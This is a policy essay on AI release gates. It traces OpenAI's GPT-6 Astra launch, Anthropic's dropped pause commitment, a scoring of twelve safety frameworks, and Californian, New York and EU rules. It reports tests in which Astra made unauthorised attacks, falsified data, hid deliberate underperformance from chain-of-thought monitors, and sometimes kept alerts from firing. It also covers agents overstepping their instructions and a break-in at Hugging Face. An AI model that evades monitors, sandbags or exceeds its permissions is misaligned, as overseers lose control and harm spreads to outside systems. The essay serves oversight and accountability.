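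Redactions can still hide a great deal from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is respectable, since faster competitors could make everyone less safe, but the removal also suits Anthropic commercially. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

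Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit for a release gate, because every model is internal until it passes the gate. The public may learn of a problem only after the model has been released, even if the problem should have delayed the release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. If the findings arrive early enough, the directors can act on them before the model is released.

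## One gate followed through: the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 left a fuller public record than most launches. The company announced its worries about the model four weeks before the release, gave its conclusions two days before, and published a long system card on the day. An outsider can reconstruct much of the gate from these documents. The capability thresholds OpenAI quoted are those in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025).

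### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large advance in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. Version 2 requires a halt in development only for a model that has reached Critical, but OpenAI still took precautions. Besides the August pauses and extra monitoring, it strengthened the encryption of Astra's weights.

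The company published no scores that day. Its evidence came from its own tests and unnamed experts. It cited no independent check, though it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. In the announcement, the company didn't say which person or committee reached the conclusion.

### 1 September: Critical, but safe enough to release

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

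The best evidence for the first finding came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without suggesting any ideas. Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

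Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the test supplies known flaws, their patches and debugging tools, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can break into any given browser without that help. Some of the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data. Astra succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time on flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, although OpenAI calculates the two scores differently.

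For the safeguards, OpenAI published two requirements on the same day that it announced it had met them:

1. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets.
2. They must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation.

These are the closest public match to the Critical standard that version 2 lacks, but OpenAI attached no numbers to "robustly" or "rapidly". It also published them four days after restarting the large training run it had held back in August. It may have had a fuller internal standard by the time of the restart, but outsiders can't tell.

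All the results published that day were OpenAI's own. In one test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, testers planted vulnerable services outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted those services in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. A new round of red-teaming was still under way when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that two OpenAI staff members briefed reporters, but OpenAI's post doesn't name who made the decision.

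### 3 September: the release

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out to paying ChatGPT users and through its API over the following week. According to the system card, the internal Safeguards Report informed a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI gives no date for either step and doesn't disclose whether any adviser disagreed.

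The card also contained the first results from outside testers. One of them, the security company Irregular, published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Tester | Subject | Main result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems; Sol solved 34 | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| SecureBio | Biological safeguards | Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse; Sol refused 66.2% | Answers that get past the safeguards can vary in danger |
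| Four unnamed red-teaming companies | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | Hours and number of attempts not published |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unauthorised actions, and how easily people can monitor the model | Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations but did not sabotage safety research | Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs; Sol did in 36% | Three days of testing |

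Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical involve hardened targets, and Irregular did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened ones. The Critical finding therefore depends largely on OpenAI's in-house experts and is stricter than the outside evidence required.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's planted-services test had suggested the opposite, and that was the only comparison readers of the system card had on launch day. Neither test settles the matter, because nobody yet knows how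 much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour.

### What the 91.5 per cent measures

The most quoted safeguard result is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI had other AI models write the test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate Astra's training data. The test left out the real product's filters, which should stop some of the 8.5 per cent of prompts that Astra did not refuse.

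Other results make the improvement look less clear. In the same set of tests, Astra refused between 94.7 and 98.3 per cent of prompts about biology and violence, so it scored lowest in the one area where OpenAI rates it Critical. On a separate safety test drawn from real cyber conversations, Astra scored 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983.

I found no pass mark for any of these results in the framework, the two announcements or the system card. Even if OpenAI privately required 90 per cent on the jailbreak test, we could not be 95 per cent confident that Astra passed, because the confidence interval for its score runs from 88.4 to 94.4 per cent.

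The biology tests do have published thresholds. For example, a score above 31 per cent on a set of virology questions suggests High capability. But these thresholds help OpenAI decide how dangerous the model is and can't show whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also introduced three of the four current tests for Critical capability in biology in the same document as Astra's results.

Meta's framework gives an illustrative criterion of 80 per cent safe responses on BioTIER, the test SecureBio used. If Meta and SecureBio score answers in the same way, Astra's 82.9 per cent would pass and Sol's 66.2 per cent would fail. OpenAI never adopted that criterion, and 80 per cent may be too low, but people can debate a threshold once it is published.

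As far as the public record shows, the results counted as sufficient because the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient. Most of the published numbers compare Astra with Sol. These comparisons show progress, but a more dangerous model needs better safeguards than its predecessor, and the comparisons don't show how much better they need to be.

### A traceability table from the public record

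The table below uses the same headings as the invented company's table, except for expiry. An empty cell means that the information is not in OpenAI's announcements or system card.

| Requirement | Owner | Evidence item | Acceptance criterion | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users cannot get Critical-level hacking help | | Jailbreak tests; automated and human red-teaming | | Four unnamed red-teaming companies, for jailbreaks |
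| OpenAI can detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model | | Alignment tests; simulated use on 54,218 internal tasks; tests of the monitors | | AISI and Apollo tested the model's behaviour; no outside verifier for the monitors |
| Astra is secure during development | | Description of isolation, encryption and monitoring | | |
| Biological safeguards meet the High standard | | Refusal tests; BioTIER results | | SecureBio |
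| Only vetted users get the advanced cyber functions | | Access rules; task completion rates with and without special access | | |

OpenAI may have filled in the blank columns internally, but if a safeguard fails, the public can't tell who was responsible for it or whether it ever met its target.

Astra's release was better verified than most earlier launches, but there is a gap in the checks on hacking, where the danger is greatest. OpenAI had said in August that government agencies would help test Astra's capabilities, but the only outside assessment of hacking ability in the card is Irregular's. AISI's published contributions cover the model's behaviour and how easily people can monitor it.

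### Two gates for one model

OpenAI first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) describes this as a staged release.

With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Some limits remain even for vetted users, who could get Astra to complete only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

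OpenAI has to keep Astra from doing dangerous work for any member of the public who asks, and it has to make sure that only the right people use vetted access. A high refusal rate is good evidence for the public gate but almost irrelevant to the vetted one, where the evidence should cover identity checks, account security and the monitoring of what users do. OpenAI requires vetted individuals to verify their identity and turn on extra account security, and it lists stolen accounts among the threats it considered. But the system card doesn't report how often the checks admit the wrong person or how quickly staff would notice a hijacked account.

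OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would also block some legitimate work by people trying to repair their systems before attackers reach them. On 5 November it widened what it offers defenders with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model with its own system card. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model.

Astra went through more testing at the end of September, when OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that use the model to handle recurring work. None of 16,600 malicious emails got a dot to take an unauthorised action. But when testers gave the agents ten tasks between the first and the last instead of five, the share of runs in which they moderately overstepped their instructions rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent. OpenAI published these results in an appendix, again without a pass mark.

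### The dispute over monitoring

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI justifies the release by arguing that Astra resists misuse better than Sol, stays within its instructions more reliably, and runs under a new monitoring system that can stop it. OpenAI concedes in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, emphasises that OpenAI released the model despite its own warning.

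The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra can control this text far better than Sol can. In one experiment, testers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this without instructions, but the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on low test scores, which are weaker evidence if a model could fake them undetected.

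OpenAI replies that good alignment is the main protection and monitoring is only a second layer. Its monitors also work much better when they check the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In a test of sabotage against OpenAI's own systems, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor of this kind, though it sometimes kept the production system from raising its most urgent alert.

Outside commentators had reservations. eWeek noted that a safer model is not necessarily easier to monitor, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* said the outside testing added "texture rather than reassurance".

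Relying on alignment to make up for weaker monitoring is reasonable only if the evidence for alignment doesn't depend on the same monitoring, and some of it does. In the simulation of internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the chain of thought, so part of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. The much lower rate of falsified data that Apollo found is also weak evidence, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo itself did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

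This leaves the second requirement, on unauthorised actions, much less well supported than the first, though it doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake. OpenAI has committed not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" for later models unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

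## What holds a developer to its own gates

OpenAI wrote the framework it applied to Astra, and it can rewrite that framework. Every developer with a published policy is in the same position. The argument that release gates make releases safer therefore depends on four premises:

1. The requirement tracks the danger.
2. The evidence shows whether the model meets the requirement.
3. The decider refuses when the model doesn't meet it.
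4. Nobody rewrites the requirement to fit the result.

The first premise holds only roughly, because companies word their thresholds loosely and have to describe dangers that nobody has seen yet. The second is getting harder to satisfy, because models now reach the top scores on many tests and often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested.

The other two depend more on what a company is willing to do than on what it knows. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company can be good at risk evaluation but bad at capability restraint.

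A company that can rewrite a requirement can avoid ever breaking it. A perfect compliance record could therefore mean that executives refused to approve releases whenever they should have, or that they changed the requirements first.

### Whether the decider will refuse

Companies seldom announce that they have refused a release, so the evidence is thin. If a review forum turns down a model in March and approves a repaired version in May, the public sees only the May launch. The cases outsiders do hear about are mostly launches that went ahead with a requirement unmet.

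Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, which reports the model's tests and limits, some weeks later. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Both companies launched their models before outsiders could check the evidence. Neither case shows that the model had failed a requirement, since the company's own reviewers may have seen good evidence before the launch.

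The training delays of 2026 are fairly good evidence that leaders will stop work when they are alarmed, but much weaker evidence that they would stop because of a failed test that nobody outside the company had heard about. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models for weeks, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", so executives can evidently refuse to proceed when money is at stake. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had caused trouble outside the company, and Anthropic's policy didn't require it to wait. Only OpenAI's August measures were partly a response to a threshold in a framework.

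The person who decides on a release also has an incentive to approve it. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. An executive who approves it will look right 999 times out of 1,000, while one who refuses will have given up income for no visible reason. Several years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the gate works.

### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

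Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed that language. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the more modest commitments it still makes unilaterally.

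Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the promise. Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed some thresholds, which weakened its case when it asked others to act. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, for instance, considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

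Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change with an argument that bears on the third premise. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to stop, possibly for years, because he saw no realistic way to build the required security in time. The people assessing the models knew this, and were under great pressure to find that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were nearly ready. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. When stopping would seriously harm the developer, the prospect can bias the evidence as well as discourage the person deciding whether to stop.

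Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would do much good. Some rivals are close behind and would treat it as an opportunity, and governments might dismiss it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Karnofsky thinks requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 rules led many departments to cooperate on filters that resist jailbreaks, but the higher levels were too daunting and vague to create similar urgency. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

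The argument about pressure is convincing, and it applies equally to OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. But it would also justify removing any serious consequence. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and had someone with no stake in the launch judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to match or beat its bounty programme at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The page preserves the goal's original wording, so readers can check that Anthropic didn't make it easier. However, the Roadmap's goals are targets rather than gates, because missing one doesn't block anything.

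### The dispute over the change

GovAI's reviewers at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind its rivals, keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The reviewers prefer the third, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

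They still see drawbacks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and justifies deployment anyway will probably draw less. Other companies may copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also argue that if the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 partly address that last criticism.

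Other critics are harsher. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

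The objection to the timing of the change is hard to answer. A promise to pause matters most as models approach the dangerous levels, and Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached those levels because it expected the old requirements to be very hard to meet. It did at least change the rule openly, explain why, and do so before declaring that any model required the higher safeguards.

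xAI's case looks more like rewriting a requirement to fit a result. According to Stelling and colleagues, an early draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those in the draft, and in August it published a final framework without them. A draft isn't a commitment, so xAI broke no promise, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have expected further safeguards and not a new text.

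Companies have to revise frameworks that they wrote before they understood the dangers. A rule that changes weakening a requirement don't apply to models already in training would separate most honest revisions from convenient ones. A company could still correct a mistaken requirement for later models.

### Clauses on competitors

A company can also lower its safeguards without rewriting its framework, if the framework lets it respond to what rivals do. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) allows this when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that its adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

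Anthropic's clause has grown broader with each major version, as GovAI's history of it shows:

| Version | What rivals' conduct allows Anthropic to do |
|---|---|
| First (September 2023) | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent |
| Second (from October 2024) | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones, while making the case for regulation to the US government |
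| Third (from February 2026) | Start from a lower level, and adopt the stronger industry-wide safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

The old commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, though few readers noticed the footnote that made it so.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and their filters stop 99, 95 and 50 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon. Attackers will go to the third company, so the first company's strict filter prevents few attacks and mostly inconveniences honest users. But under a clause like OpenAI's, the two more careful companies could weaken their filters until they stopped just over 50 per cent of attempts, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken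 standards across the industry in this way.

The argument also works only for misuse. An attacker can switch to a rival's model, but a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape control. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to defend.

Version 3.0 has a second clause that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it commits to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. GovAI welcomes this as support for a race to the top. The clause may rarely apply, because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, so Anthropic would struggle to get the evidence.

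### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the published frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each score runs from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

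| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
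| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median (last row).

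Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on the commitment to stop when safeguards fall short, with 50 per cent each. The other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", so giving it the same score as Anthropic's old promise looks generous. No company scored above 10 per cent for quantifying how well its misuse safeguards must work.

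The scores cover only published promises, so a company scores well for good promises even if it ignores them, and strong private practices don't make up for a short framework. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

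Even so, the low scores help explain why there are so few clear breaches, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" almost never has to break or revise that promise.

### What the law adds

A law can set a release gate itself, require a developer to follow the gates it has written, or only require it to disclose what it does. The American state laws mostly do the last two, while the European rules come closest to setting gates themselves.

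| Law | Does it set a gate? | Must a developer keep its own? | Main disclosures | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Framework, a report on each new frontier model, and regular risk summaries for the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Yes, on similar terms | Framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
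| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Yes, though the developer decides what risk is acceptable | Yes | A Model Report for the EU's AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release, and the state can fine them for violating that framework. Ignoring a gate is therefore now illegal as well as damaging to a developer's reputation, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

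SB 53 does much less for the fourth premise. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in under half an hour, so the publicity and the lawsuit would hurt far more. The risk of being fined for breaking a precise commitment also gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

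New York nearly went further and set a gate by law. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

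### The European gate

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply. A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

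METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) translates the code into a framework for an imaginary developer. Four of its parts correspond closely to parts of a release gate:

- **Decision on acceptable risk.** The developer goes ahead with development, market release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable.
- **Model Report.** Before the model goes on the market, the developer documents its risks and safeguards, and it updates the report when they change materially.
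- **Allocation of responsibility.** The developer assigns oversight, ownership, support and assurance for each systemic risk across the organisation. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring named owners.
- **External evaluators.** Independent evaluators get access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

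METR's draft also shows how precise such a gate could be. One of its example thresholds is met when a model solves half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The company must have security at RAND's third level before developing such a model, and must check users' identities before releasing the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough, but anyone could tell whether the company had them.

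The code lets each developer choose its own thresholds and judge its own risks. The AI Office receives the Model Report but doesn't have to approve it before launch. The code is therefore not "release gate regulation" in Belfield's sense, in which a government regulator authorises each deployment.

The European Commission can still act as a late outside check. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. A fine of three per cent of annual global turnover is about eleven days' revenue, enough to influence an executive deciding whether to delay a release by a week. But a restriction imposed after launch can't recall weights the developer has already published.

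### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026, to meet both the Californian and the European rules. As a release gate, the framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that judgment. A traceability table could record the same two things for each item of evidence.

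The document is stricter than the Preparedness Framework about what counts as severe. Following the Californian law, it sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties. But it doesn't define "acceptable" any more precisely, and OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. The document also has no worked-out levels yet for harmful manipulation, which the European code covers.

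OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's halt in development at the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so California might not be able to use that law to fine the company for ignoring the halt. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law may therefore do least to enforce the companies' most demanding promises.

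OpenAI commits to publishing a log of material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Its board's Safety and Security Committee and the directors of its Irish company will also see the changes. If OpenAI weakens the framework after a model fails, the public should at least be able to see that the change came after the failure.

### The first legal actions

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). As of early December, any judgment is probably a long way off. A successful claim of this kind would not depend on what the company had promised, so vague wording would be less of a defence than it is against a fine for breaking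 a framework.

The European Commission has so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. In October its AI Office requested more information about models that had reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of whether the Commission would enforce the EU's AI rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

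It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach, with some arguing that a research exemption covers tests on models that a company has not yet put on the market. However, the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, count a model's life from the start of its main training run and require risk assessment throughout. If the exemption applies, the European gate would begin only at market release and would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents carried out during development.

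### Gates shared by all developers

When a company pauses alone, much of the harm to it comes from falling behind rivals. If every company had to stop at the same point until it met the same requirement, that harm would largely disappear, along with the main excuse for clauses about competitors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now say they want something like this.

OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in September 2026, and later asked governments to harmonise their rules and strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before deployment. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. It also proposes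 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The proposal has some parts of a gate but lacks the ones that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They also don't set a standard that the safeguards must meet. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the text as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to a first proposal. Altman and Brockman do write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but a company could endorse their whole proposal without changing anything it does.

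The suggested measure, perplexity, improves mainly in pretraining, so a developer could stay just below an agreed limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking or research. A shared threshold would need other tests as well, preferably run by someone with no model to release.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. The plan had three steps: evaluators working inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. By November, when Amodei turned to legislation, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to the first for the whole industry. A legal requirement would satisfy the third premise better than an agreement among companies, since a rival could leave an agreement whenever it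 fell behind.

Some people who want a slowdown think gates are the wrong tool. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover first objects that such a rule acts too late, comparing it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects. Before the company halts, someone might steal its methods, even if the company never deploys a dangerous model.

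The second objection concerns the first two premises. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and dangerous development would continue with their approval. The rule might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety, or delay useful models for too long.

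As a stopgap, Westover prefers blunt limits, such as a six-month lag before a company may use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for such research. An inspector could check either without deciding whether a model is safe, and a company would find it much harder to argue its way past them. But they hold back a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. They could still be combined with a gate, so that the lag applies to everyone and a model that fails its safety requirements waits longer.

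Foreign competition would also limit a rule that covered only American companies. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, and thinks it is larger than it looks because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. That lead leaves room for shared gates that add weeks of delay, and perhaps for a six-month lag. If the requirements take years to meet, American companies could meet them and keep their lead only if Chinese developers accepted a similar gate.
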